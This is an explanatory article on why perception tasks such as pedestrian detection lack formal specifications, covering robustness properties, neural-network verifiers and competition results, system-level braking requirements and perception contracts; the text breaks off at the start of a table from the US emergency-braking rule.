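# Formal specification of perception tasks in verified AI

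## Why "detect a pedestrian" has no formal definition

Formal verification checks, by proof or systematic search, whether a system meets its formal specification in a modelled environment. A formal specification is a mathematical statement of what the system must do, written so that a program can check it. Engineers have used these methods for decades on computer chips and software, where the requirement is often easy to write down. Requirements are harder to write down for systems that observe the world through a camera. Nobody has stated mathematically which images contain a pedestrian, even though carmakers already sell cars that brake for pedestrians.

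Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry coined the term "hard-to-formalize task" in "Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence", a survey of the obstacles to applying formal verification to AI. The term describes tasks whose correct output has no known mathematical definition, such as recognising pedestrians.

### What a verifier needs

A verifier takes a model of the system (S), a model of the environment in which the system runs (E), and the property the system should have (Φ), and checks whether S satisfies Φ when running in E. If it does not, the verifier usually produces a counterexample, which is a particular run in which Φ fails. If it does, the guarantee covers everything in E, including situations that nobody has tried. The guarantee does not cover anything that E leaves out, and it is of little use if Φ is the wrong property.

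The scheme works well for sorting a list. *Loop invariants* (2012), a survey of how programmers prove loops correct, builds Φ from two conditions on arrays, which are lists with numbered positions. The condition sorted(a) holds if a[i] ≤ a[i+1] at every position i except the last. The condition perm(a, b) holds if a and b contain the same elements, each the same number of times. A sorting program must meet both conditions, because a program that overwrites every entry with zero would meet the first, and a program that does nothing would meet the second. For any input list, the two conditions together determine whether the output is correct.

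In *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, Beckert, Schiffl and colleagues used a specification of this kind to prove the quicksort in Java's standard library correct. The code belongs to a class of more than 3,000 lines that switches between four sorting algorithms. The top-level specification is a few lines long and would be the same for any other sorting algorithm.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry use the example of an automatic emergency braking system. A camera films the road ahead, and a neural network, the system's perception component, turns the images into statements about the world, such as "pedestrian" and a position. A controller uses those statements to decide whether to brake, and the vehicle's response changes what the camera films next. The camera, neural network, controller and vehicle make up S. The road, the light, the other traffic and the people who might step off the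 kerb belong to E.

A candidate Φ for the system as a whole is not hard to find. In *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, Seshia (2021) gives the goal as braking when an obstacle is near, so as to keep a minimum safety distance, and distance can be expressed mathematically. But a Φ for the detector alone would have to read something like "the output is 'pedestrian' exactly when the image shows a pedestrian", and "the image shows a pedestrian" is plain English, not mathematics. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) introduces its subject with the same contrast: properties of ordinary programs, such as termination, come naturally, while it can be unclear what correctness means for a neural network.

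### From a question to a named problem

"Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence" began as a white paper in mid-2016 and appeared in revised form in *Communications of the ACM* in 2022. It sets out five challenges: modelling the environment, writing formal specifications, modelling systems that learn, making the computations scale, and designing systems to be correct from the start.

The early version asked how to specify a single module, the component of a self-driving car that distinguishes humans from other objects. The 2022 version places this problem in a broader category, hard-to-formalize tasks, which also includes language processing. It calls formally defining each type of road user and object "extremely difficult, if not impossible" and adds that the difficulty exists for any implementation of the module, not only those that use deep learning.

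Even if the neural network were replaced with well-commented code that a person could read line by line, the verifier would still have no specification Φ to check the code against. The network's opacity is a real obstacle to a separate task, modelling and analysing the system S.

In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) examined the software verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. They estimated how many become unusable without a specification or a readable implementation, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the methods in each group become unusable, even when engineers can read the implementation. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, about three quarters of the verification methods become unusable,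 but nearly all the testing methods still work, so the loss of testing methods is due almost entirely to the missing specification.

### A definition that fails

Salay and Czarnecki try to write the definition. They treat the detector as a function from pixel arrays to "yes" or "no", and they call a specification complete if it allows exactly one output for each legal input. Their candidate condition is that a pedestrian is an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and standing upright. In logical notation, it is roughly as follows.

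An object x satisfies Pedestrian(x) if it contains two distinct legs, two distinct arms, a torso and a head, and these parts are connected.

A computer can evaluate sorted(a) by comparing numbers, but it has no comparable procedure for Leg(l₁), even though the two definitions look much alike. To evaluate Leg(l₁) on an image, someone would have to define which arrangements of pixels are legs, which is the original problem again. The formula therefore replaces one undefined concept with four, or five counting "connect". Salay and Czarnecki call this a grounding problem, after the question in cognitive science of how symbols come to refer to things. One remedy they discuss is a jointed model of the body that a program can fit to an image, but engineers train such models partly from examples, so part of the definition still comes from data.

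The same move turns up in current work. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a framework for monitoring AI systems while they run, offers this as a formal version of "detect pedestrians reliably":

G((dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) ⇒ F[0, 0.1](conf > 0.8))

Under this formula, whenever an object is less than 30 metres away and is a pedestrian, the detector's confidence must exceed 0.8 within a tenth of a second. The car can compute distance and confidence, but the value of is_ped has to come from a pedestrian detector. If the detector being specified supplies it, then missing a pedestrian makes is_ped false, the "if" part fails, and the formula counts as satisfied. If a different detector supplies it, that detector needs its own specification. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) still describes writing specifications for such systems as an open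 challenge, and points out that each new concept in the requirements may call for a new perception module to recognise it.

Even if someone defined legs and arms, the anatomical condition would still give wrong answers. In an image, a life-size poster of a standing man has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, but it is not a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki propose the condition only as a sufficient one, true "with high likelihood", and the poster is an exception. They suggest that context could help, for instance a rule that a figure in a shop window does not count because it may be a mannequin, but "shop window" has no definition either.

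The condition also produces the opposite error. It misses people whom Salay and Czarnecki count as pedestrians, including a person sitting in a wheelchair, a person who has lost an arm, and a person whose head is behind another object. They can offer a condition that nearly every pedestrian meets, being under eight feet tall, but dogs and postboxes meet it too. Rules like these can still be useful as partial specifications, but they don't settle most of the cases a detector exists to decide.

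Annotators need instructions for these cases, and datasets have chosen different rules. *CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) restricts "pedestrian" to people walking, running or standing, and puts sitting people in a separate category. It marks posters, statues and mannequins as regions to ignore, so a detector is not penalized for labeling a poster as a pedestrian. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2018) puts posters and reflections in a separate class and counts such detections as errors. Depictions and reflections were among the main sources of false alarms for the paper's best detector.

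The classification of wheelchair users varies even more. Braun and colleagues label them as riders and list the wheelchair as a vehicle, alongside bicycles and motorbikes. *nuScenes* (2019), another driving dataset, has a wheelchair class, but its detection task omits that class because the dataset's makers removed classes with fewer than 10,000 annotations. According to *Enumeration PedestrianCategory*, the simulation standard from the industry body ASAM treated a wheelchair as a kind of pedestrian up to version 1.3. Version 1.4 deprecates that entry in favour of a vehicle category but keeps "animal" on the pedestrian list. The sample annotation rules in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) define a pedestrian as "any live person on foot", which puts wheelchair users among the riders. The word "live" also excludes a person on a poster. Annotators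 understand that word at once, but no one has a formula for it.

These choices are all reasonable because they suit different purposes, such as predicting how fast somebody will move. They suggest that "pedestrian" has no exact boundary to discover, and that any formal definition would have to impose one.

### Labelled images in place of a definition

Machine-learning engineers work without a formal definition. They collect images, have people give each one a reference label that counts as the correct answer, and judge the detector by how often it agrees with those labels. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry call this approach "data as specification" and note that labelled data is often the only specification a perception component has.

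The labels define the correct answer for finitely many images and leave it undefined for all others. EuroCity Persons, a large collection for its time, has about 47,300 images. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels, the size in the braking example, has 1.8 million values, each with 256 possibilities, so the number of possible images has more than four million digits. Nearly all of those images are meaningless noise, but nobody can define mathematically which ones are not. The labels also leave gaps within the collection. Braun and colleagues had their annotators draw an "ignore" region around people too small to label, groups too dense to separate, and objects they doubted belonged to the class. The collection has about 95,500 such regions, compared with about 218,500 labelled pedestrians.

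Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set cannot replace a specification. Nothing guarantees that it represents the inputs a car will encounter, dangerous cases tend to be rare and therefore scarce in the data, and the streets may change after engineers collect it. Training is also not verification, because it only fits the network to the examples.

*Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, a 2012 paper by Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues from the testing company TÜV SÜD and the supplier Bosch, shows how this problem affects safety engineering. Under the standard, engineers start from a safety goal, for example that the emergency brake must not fire unintentionally. They refine it step by step into requirements for the system, then for the software, and check each step against the one above. Physics lets them do this for anti-lock brakes, but for object recognition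 they have only sample data, so they cannot refine the system's safety requirements into software requirements and check them in the same way.

Below the break, engineers can still verify that the learning algorithm runs as designed and that each artificial neuron computes what it should. But the samples are the only standard of correctness available, so a program that handles them correctly can pass every check and still violate the safety goal. Spanfelner and colleagues give the example of an emergency brake that relies on radar and should fire only when a collision is unavoidable. Their radar does not measure height, so a drink can or a gully cover may look like a car, and the brake fires with traffic close behind. A better sensor would help with the can but not with the general problem. Developers test such systems on dummy cars that look real to the sensor but do no damage when hit,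 so braking for one is, strictly speaking, also a mistake.

Complete specifications can fail in a similar way. Spanfelner and colleagues cite a case that reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2009, in which an airbag's designers had used a certain acceleration to define "accident". A pothole produced that acceleration, the airbag opened, and the car crashed, although nothing suggested that the software had departed from its specification. Engineers can study an acceleration threshold beforehand and estimate how often it will be wrong, but Spanfelner and colleagues argue that nobody can judge in advance, even in theory, the effect of a rule learned from samples. They propose running enough tests to estimate how often the system violates its goal and comparing that rate with an agreed acceptable rate. That may well be sensible, but it gives up on proof for this part of the system.

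Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry want to keep as much of the proof as they can. They make three proposals, and Seshia matches each to a different difficulty. The first, for tasks that are hard to define, is to start from a system-level specification, such as the distance the car must keep, and derive from it what the detector has to get right. The second addresses the mismatch between formal methods, which use true or false values, and machine learning, which uses scores. It is to combine Boolean specifications, which are easier to put together, with quantitative ones, which are easier to optimise. The third, for when only labelled data is available, is to use algorithms to infer a specification from the data. This technique is known as specification mining, and its result may be neither exact nor readable by people.

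## Requiring nearby images to get the same answer

Engineers who have no formula for "pedestrian" can still compare a detector's answers on two images. If a photograph shows a pedestrian, a copy with some pixels made very slightly lighter or darker should show one too. A detector that gives different answers for the two images is wrong about one of them. The requirement that the answer stay the same under such small changes is called local robustness, and most research on verifying neural networks concerns it. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues explain in *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) that local robustness is well defined even when the whole task cannot be specified.

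### Local and global robustness

A network is locally robust at an image x, for a radius ε, if it assigns the same label to x and to every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε. Here ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so all the pixels may change at once, each by at most ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 1/255 is one brightness step in an ordinary digital image.

A toy detector illustrates such a proof. It takes two pixels, a and b, computes the score 2a − b − 0.5, and outputs "pedestrian" when the score is positive. The image (0.8, 0.4) scores 0.7. If each pixel can change by at most ε, the lowest possible score is 0.7 − 3ε, because lowering a by ε subtracts 2ε and raising b by ε subtracts another ε. This score is positive for any ε below about 0.233, so every image within ε of the original gets the same answer. At ε = 0.25 the proof fails, and the image (0.55,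 0.65), which scores −0.05, is a counterexample.

This calculation does not depend on what the image shows. If (0.8, 0.4) is a picture of a postbox, the proof still succeeds, and it guarantees that the detector also mistakes every nearby image for a pedestrian. Stability can help establish correctness only after someone supplies a correct reference label for x.

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, put the many published versions of robustness into one general form. They describe a search by an adversary, who starts from x and looks for an altered input x* that meets three constraints:

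- x* belongs to a set of allowed inputs (in the toy example, both pixels lie between 0 and 1);
- x* is close enough to x under a chosen distance (no pixel has moved by more than ε);
- the network's behaviour on x* meets the adversary's goal (the score is zero or less).

If such an x* exists, the network has failed at x, and a verifier tries to prove that none exists. The adversary takes the place of the environment E in the verification scheme. Changing one constraint gives a different kind of robustness. For example, the adversary may aim for one particular wrong label or for any wrong label, and the distance may count how many pixels changed instead of measuring how much each one changed.

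Local robustness covers only the surroundings of chosen images. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, give two ways to extend it to all inputs, which they call global robustness. One is to demand local robustness at every x. If the adversary's goal is "any label but the correct one", this needs the correct label of every possible image, which nobody has. The other compares pairs of images and needs no labels:

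for all x₁ and x₂, if x₁ and x₂ are less than β apart, then f(x₁) ≈ f(x₂)

Here f is the network and ≈ means that two outputs are similar. If similar meant equal, a detector that answers only yes or no could pass only by giving every image the same answer. This is because a long series of tiny changes can turn a photograph of a pedestrian into a photograph of an empty road, and if no single change may alter the answer, both photographs must get the same one. The formula becomes usable with a looser ≈, such as "the scores differ only slightly", and Seshia and colleagues leave that choice open.

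### How a verifier settles a query

A query to a verifier consists of a network, a condition on its input and a condition on its output. In the format that most tools share, the two conditions together describe a counterexample. The input condition requires each pixel to be within ε of its value in the image x, and the output condition requires some other label to score at least as high as the right one. The verifier proves the property by showing that no input meets both conditions.

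One way to check whether all nearby images get the same answer is to solve the problem exactly. Many image networks consist of weighted sums followed by a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each ReLU therefore has two cases, and the arithmetic is linear in each. The solver Marabou extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints, to handle these cases. But a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, so exact solving becomes much slower as networks grow.

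Bound propagation is faster. The tool starts with each pixel's range and computes, layer by layer, a range that is sure to contain each neuron's value. On the toy detector this gives exactly 0.7 − 3ε. On deeper networks the ranges become too wide, because simple ranges don't record how neurons depend on each other. If two neurons both equal a pixel that lies between 0.7 and 0.9, their difference is always zero, but subtracting one range from the other gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. The final range proves the property if it excludes a wrong answer, but the property may still be true if it doesn't.

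The strongest tools combine the two ideas. They carry linear formulas instead of plain ranges through the network. If the result is inconclusive, they split the problem into smaller cases and bound each one again.

### What the tools can now prove

Research groups compare their verifiers at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists 16 sets of problems in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports 24 sets, with 3,373 queries. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, about 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple entry that used bound propagation without splitting produced 544 proofs. The runner-up, Vibecheck, whose makers built it in two months with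 an AI coding assistant, settled 3,108 queries.

Most of these queries have nothing to do with recognising objects (nearly a third concern sentence classification), so the overall rate is a poor guide to perception. The winner's results on image classifiers vary much more:

| Classifier | Parameters | Queries | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, everyday objects | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
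| TinyImageNet, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers, 10 classes | about 70,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The VGG-16 result is impressive for a network of that size, but in some of those queries only a single pixel can change. The vision transformers have two or three layers, and the radius was 1/255. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. That figure calls for some caution because the makers of this problem set had removed most of the cases with counterexamples, leaving few chances to catch a tool that wrongly answers "proved". Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition does not yet require proofs that a second program could check. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs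 as a longer-term goal.

The traffic-sign networks, whose weights are restricted to +1 and −1, are the closest of these to a road camera's task. No tool proved any property of them.

Detectors that also locate objects need a different output condition. The competition includes a reduced version of the object detector YOLOv2, with a much smaller core network and images of 52 by 52 pixels. The network divides each image into a 13 by 13 grid and proposes five boxes per cell, each with a position, a class and a confidence. The property holds if, under every allowed change, at least one box still predicts the same object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases. But a detector could satisfy this condition and still add a phantom pedestrian elsewhere in the image, which can make an emergency brake fire for no reason.

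### Languages for richer requirements

A verification tool can only prove properties that users can express in its input format. The competition's format, VNN-LIB, originally allowed only one network with one input and one output, and had no official definition of what a query meant. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) supplies a formal grammar and semantics and removes several of the limits. A query can now refer to two copies of the same network, which the pairwise form of global robustness requires. It can also constrain neurons inside the network and refer to several outputs at once, such as a bounding box's coordinates and the scores for each class.

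Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but the deployed network uses rounded floating-point arithmetic, so a proof may not hold for that network. In the new version, VNN-LIB 2.0, an author who accepts this risk must declare it by giving the variables the type "real".

The CAISAR platform translates requirements written in a higher-level language into queries for nine existing verifiers. One example requires that two networks' outputs never differ by more than 0.125 on any valid input. Alberti and colleagues also want specifications to include the processing of an image before it reaches the network. Software often rescales pixel values at this stage, so a radius of 0.01 before rescaling becomes a different radius afterwards.

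Both languages make it easier to state relations between numbers, but the correct answers still have to come from reference labels. Another CAISAR example reads a file of labelled data, allows each input to change by up to 0.01, and requires the label in the file to keep the highest score.

### How well this specifies perception

Even with perfect labels, someone has to choose ε, and the task doesn't determine it. Suppose a person in a dark coat stands in front of a dark hedge at dusk, and no pixel of the person differs from the hedge behind by more than 8/255. A picture of the empty hedge is then within 8/255 of the photograph. A detector proven locally robust at that radius would report a pedestrian in both pictures, and a detector that got both right would fail verification. A smaller radius avoids the problem for this photograph but perhaps not for a darker one. To choose a safe radius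 for each image, engineers would have to know how small a change can make the pedestrian disappear, so they would still have to specify which images contain a pedestrian.

The choice of radius depends partly on what networks can achieve in practice. One of the 2026 problem sets uses networks trained to be easy to verify on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Of two networks with the same architecture, the one trained for a radius of 2/255 classifies 83.5% of test images correctly, and a verifier can prove that 66.0% are both correct and robust. For the one trained for 8/255, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. The larger radius gives a stronger guarantee for each certified image, but far fewer images are certified and the network misclassifies many more unperturbed images.

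A radius small enough to be safe may also exclude the new images that the network has to classify. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) measured the distances between images of the same digit in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For every digit, even the two closest images were much further apart than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 competition. Proofs around all the training images would therefore cover almost none of the test images. The paper also shows a handwritten 1 whose nearest training image is further away than an altered image that the network misclassifies as an 8. Widening the radius would therefore bring in errors before it reached the test image.

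The choice of distance explains much of this. ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel, so moving a black stroke one pixel sideways on white paper produces nearly the maximum distance. The same happens when a pedestrian in a dark coat takes a step in front of a white wall. People would hardly notice the difference between the two frames, but a proof about the first does not apply to the second.

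Geng and colleagues propose to describe the right region by which neurons in the network are active. For each digit, they list the neurons that are active (have a positive output) for nearly all the training images of that digit, and the neurons that are inactive for nearly all of them. This list is a neural activation pattern. A parameter δ sets how consistent a neuron must be to go on the list. At δ = 0.99, it must be in the same state for at least 99% of the digit's training images. An image follows the pattern if all the listed neurons are in their listed states.

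For the digit 1 at δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that every input that follows the pattern gets the label 1, however far it is from any training image. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 (84%) follow the pattern, and no image of another digit does. Across all ten digits, 7,815 of the 10,000 test images follow the pattern for their own digit, and 24 follow the pattern for a different one. Setting δ to 1 loosens the pattern, which raises coverage of the digit 1 to 99%, but eight images of other digits then follow it too. Lowering δ to 0.9 adds neurons to the list and cuts coverage to 11%.

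The method is harder to apply to photographs. For CIFAR-10, no pattern exists at δ = 1. Geng and colleagues combined looser settings with an ordinary radius. They tested seven images for which tools had already found counterexamples. At a radius of 0.12, ten times the original, they proved three of the seven robust against one chosen wrong label, provided that the altered image also followed the pattern.

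Geng and colleagues describe the pattern for 1 as "a candidate machine-checkable definition of digit 1" in MNIST. It is machine-checkable, and it covers unseen images in a way that small radii do not. But it is much less convincing as a definition of correctness, because the pattern and the label both come from the network under test. If a pedestrian detector has learned to ignore wheelchair users, its pattern for "no pedestrian" will include them, and a verifier could then prove that the detector always ignores them. Retraining the network also changes the pattern, even though what counts as a pedestrian stays the same. Geng and colleagues found test images whose patterns disagreed with their labels, and had to look at the images to judge that some of the labels were wrong. Activation patterns seem more useful for identifying regions where a network behaves consistently, so that people can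 check what those regions contain.

### Similar scenes instead of similar pixels

Several years earlier, Seshia and colleagues had proposed to measure similarity in the world instead of in the image. They describe what is in front of the camera by a scene state s, a list of facts such as the positions of cars and pedestrians and the properties of the road. A renderer R turns the scene state into an image. Semantic robustness is then the following requirement:

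for all scene states s and s′, if s ≈ s′, R(s) = x and R(s′) = x′, then f(x) ≈ f(x′)

This formula handles both awkward cases above. When a pedestrian takes one step, the scene stays similar, so the detector's answers must be similar even though many pixels have changed. The hedge with a person and the hedge without one are different scenes, so the formula doesn't require the same answer for both, even though their pixels are close.

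Verifiers can already check small versions of the idea. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns indoor object recognition from a moving camera. Its makers use a detailed three-dimensional model of the room to work out the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement, and the verifier checks every image within those limits. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 cases and refuted six. However, the movements are only on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

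Another set is closer to emergency braking and has an output condition about position. A generator network takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces an image of a vehicle at that distance ahead. A second network estimates the distance from the image. When the inputs vary within a small range, the estimate must stay within a slightly wider range around the original distance. α,β-CROWN proved eight of 21 cases and found counterexamples for 12. Here the generator serves as the renderer R, and it was also trained on examples. A proof shows that the two networks are consistent with each other about distance, but both could be inaccurate for real camera images.

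The general formula doesn't define which facts belong in s, when two scenes count as similar, or how R should imitate a real camera, which can record many different images of the same scene. Seshia and colleagues say that much of this work remains to be done. Borderline cases are a problem again, because a pedestrian can walk out of view in very small steps and a yes-or-no detector has to change its answer at some point. The formula also accepts a detector that never reports a pedestrian, since it gives every scene the same answer. Ruling out that detector takes a further requirement that specifies which answers are acceptable in a given scene.

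## Specifying the braking system instead of the detector

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry's first proposal is to specify the whole car instead of the detector. In support, they cite a saying among researchers: "when the problem is too hard, perhaps we should change the problem". They expect a system-level specification, a requirement on the behaviour of the whole system, to be easier to write in many, if not most, cases.

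### A requirement in metres

For a self-driving car, the requirement can look like this:

G[AV moving ⇒ dist(AV, object) > Δ]

AV is the autonomous vehicle, dist(AV, object) is its distance from an object, and Δ is the smallest distance allowed. The arrow means "if ... then", so the formula doesn't apply to a parked car, which people may walk up to. G, for "globally", means that the condition must hold at every moment of the drive. The formula is written in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing how things change over time, and has no terms for pedestrians or images.

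As written, the formula is too strict for a real street. With Δ at 2 metres, a car violates the formula when it passes parked vehicles one metre to its side. A practical version would count only objects in the car's path, which is fairly easy to specify because the path can be defined geometrically.

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) uses signal temporal logic, which gives each formula a number as well as a truth value. For dist > Δ the number is dist − Δ, and for G it is the smallest value over the whole run. Suppose Δ is 2 m and a moving car records distances of 9, 6 and 4.5 m. The differences are 7, 4 and 2.5 m, so the requirement holds with a margin of 2.5 m. If the next reading were 1.5 m with the car still moving, the margin would be −0.5 m and the requirement would fail. A near miss and an empty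 road both satisfy the requirement, but the near miss has a smaller margin. A program searching for failures can therefore look for runs with smaller and smaller margins until one drops below zero.

### When the detector has to report

A short calculation turns the distance requirement into a requirement on the detector. Suppose the car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a pedestrian standing in its path, and Δ is 2 m. The system needs 0.5 s between the detector's report and full braking, and the car covers 7.5 m in that time. Braking at 7.5 m/s² then takes v²/2a = 15²/(2 × 7.5) = 15 m. The total is

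7.5 + 15 + 2 = 24.5 m

so the detector must report the pedestrian by the time the car is 24.5 m away. If it misses the pedestrian at 60 m and reports at 30 m, nothing is lost. If it first reports at 20 m, the car hits the pedestrian at about 6 m/s. The limit changes with the situation: it is 38.7 m at 20 m/s, and 32 m at 15 m/s on a wet road that allows braking at only 5 m/s².

This specifies when detection matters but not what counts as a pedestrian. The calculation also assumes that the pedestrian is already standing in the path. If someone steps out from behind a van 10 m ahead, no detector can ensure that the requirement is met, so a proof needs an assumption about the environment that limits how suddenly people can appear.

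The requirement is also one-sided. A detector that reports a pedestrian in every image meets it, and a car that never moves satisfies the original formula. Engineers therefore need another requirement that limits unnecessary braking.

### Finding the errors that cause crashes

For a realistic controller, engineers usually need a simulator to work out when detection matters. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia call their method compositional falsification. "Falsification" means searching for a run that violates the specification, and "compositional" means that the method analyses the neural network and the rest of the car separately before putting them back together. It has five steps:

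1. Replace the detector with an imaginary one that is always right, and simulate drives from many starting speeds and distances. If the car crashes anyway, a better detector would not have helped.
2. Repeat the simulations with a detector that is always wrong. If the car stays safe anyway, the detector's answer doesn't matter there.
3. Keep the starting points that are safe with the perfect detector and unsafe with the wrong one. These form the "region of uncertainty".
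4. Generate images of scenes in that region and look for ones that the real network misclassifies.
5. Replay those cases in the full simulation, with the real network, and see whether the car crashes.

In their main experiment, the obstacle was a stationary car, not a pedestrian. The vehicle with the braking system started up to 60 m away at up to 40 mph, and the specification required that the distance between the two never reach zero. Radar measured distances up to 30 m, and the system relied on the camera only beyond that, so the search could exclude starting distances under 30 m.

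For the fourth step, Dreossi and colleagues described each picture by three numbers: the obstacle's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. A program turned the numbers into pictures of a car on a desert highway. They could then sample from a cube, which 1,000 samples could cover fairly evenly, instead of from the space of all possible 1,000 by 600 pixel images. They tested two image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3. Inception-v3 recognised the car in more of the pictures, while AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road.

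An ordinary accuracy figure would count all misclassifications equally, but only some of AlexNet's led to collisions in simulation. With a dim picture of a car in the middle of the road, a start at 27 mph and 45 m scored −23.86, which means a collision. When the researchers moved the obstacle to the right, where AlexNet should recognise it, the same start scored 9.09 and the vehicle stopped in time. At 25 mph, a start at 40 m led to a collision, but a start at 45 m scored 7.67 despite the misclassification. Inception-v3 also missed a car only 4.88 m away, but this had no effect because the system used radar at that distance.

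The extended version of the paper adds a braking system that has to detect cows in a driving simulator. Its network reached 95% accuracy on validation images. The researchers varied the cow's position and rotation and the amount of red in the image. Most of the misclassified images they replayed led to a collision.

The method finds crashes but doesn't prove that none remain. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that it could support proofs if a verifier could cover the whole region of uncertainty, but they leave this to future work. The fourth step also requires knowing which answers are wrong, which was possible here because the program had put the car (or the cow) in the picture. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Seshia, Desai and colleagues concede that constraints derived in this way guide the search for counterexamples but are not a specification of the network.

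### Perception contracts

Perception contracts are an attempt to turn the derived constraints into a proper specification. A perception contract states, for each scene state, which perception outputs keep the whole system safe. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues developed the theory in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (2023), following earlier work by Hsieh, Li and colleagues in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*.

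In the braking example, suppose the car drives at 15 m/s and brakes once the estimated distance falls to 24.5 m. When the pedestrian is 40 m away, an estimate of 50 m is harmless, because the car has no reason to brake yet. When the pedestrian is 24.5 m away, an overestimate of even one metre makes the car brake too late to keep its margin. The contract would allow the first error and forbid the second. A fixed limit on the size of errors would be either too strict at 40 m or too loose at 24.5 m.

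Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give the definition in a compact form. Let R be an invariant, here a set of safe states that the car never leaves as long as its perception is perfect. For each state x, the contract M(x) is a set of allowed outputs. It must meet two conditions:

- **Correctness:** for every x in R and every output y in M(x), f(x, g(y)) is in R. Here g is the controller, and f gives the car's next state.
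- **Conformance:** for every x in R and every environmental condition e, such as rain or fog, h(x, e) is in M(x). Here h is the camera and the neural network together.

If the car starts in R and both conditions hold, the network always produces an output that the contract allows, so the next state is in R too, and so is every state after it. The safety theorem of Astorga and colleagues also requires the model of the environment to include everything the real environment can do.

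A verifier can prove correctness because correctness concerns only positions, speeds and the controller's program. Astorga and colleagues say that nobody can prove conformance, because there is no formal specification of which images correspond to which true state. They instead test conformance on images for which other sensors have measured the true state.

They also doubt that people could write useful contracts by hand, so they generate the contracts automatically. For each image in a set, they pair the true state with the network's estimates. A learning algorithm proposes a formula that allows all these pairs, and a verifier checks whether every output the formula allows is safe. If not, the verifier returns a counterexample and the learner tries again. One resulting contract, for a car that follows a lane, first tests whether the sum of the true distance from the lane's centre, the true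 heading angle and the network's two estimates is at least 0.163, a condition that an engineer can read but would be unlikely to think of.

Astorga and colleagues tried the method on an electric vehicle that keeps to its lane and a farm robot that drives between rows of crops. They report that the contracts captured safe perception with high precision on test images from later runs. The lane example showed that a system-level requirement can be too strict for any contract to exist. The original invariant required the vehicle to move closer to the centre line at every step. Near the line, even a very accurate network may place the vehicle on the wrong side, so it steers away from the centre. The researchers relaxed the invariant to apply only when the vehicle is far enough from the line. The relaxed invariant still keeps the vehicle in the lane.

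Later work studied aircraft. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) analyses an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates. Its contracts identify conditions in which the aircraft can land safely, and the analysis can also find conditions that may be unsafe, such as a low sun. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from staying within safe limits to settling on the intended path, and uses it to find the range of conditions in which a landing system works.

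A car on the road has no access to the true state, so it can't check its own contract while driving. Miao and colleagues' system instead estimates all the states that could have produced the network's output and acts on the riskiest. They learned this reverse mapping from data and tested it on simulated adaptive cruise control in different weather conditions. Of 45 scenarios where the original system had become unsafe, the correction kept the car safe in 33 (73%), and completion times in the corrected scenarios rose by only 2.8% on average. Nobody could prove that the learned mapping fully conformed to the network's behaviour, and Miao and colleagues attribute the failures in the other 12 scenarios to incomplete conformance.

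### Requirements that people write and test

Safety engineers also write requirements for detectors by hand. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The stopping-distance calculation can supply a requirement for such an argument, for example that the detector must report some minimum share of pedestrians within a given distance. But checking that share requires counting hits and misses against reference labels.

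The US rule on automatic emergency braking specifies the car's behaviour instead. Its text, in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires the car to warn the driver and brake without touching a test mannequin in the following situations:

| Situation | Mannequin | Car's speed (km/h) | Light |
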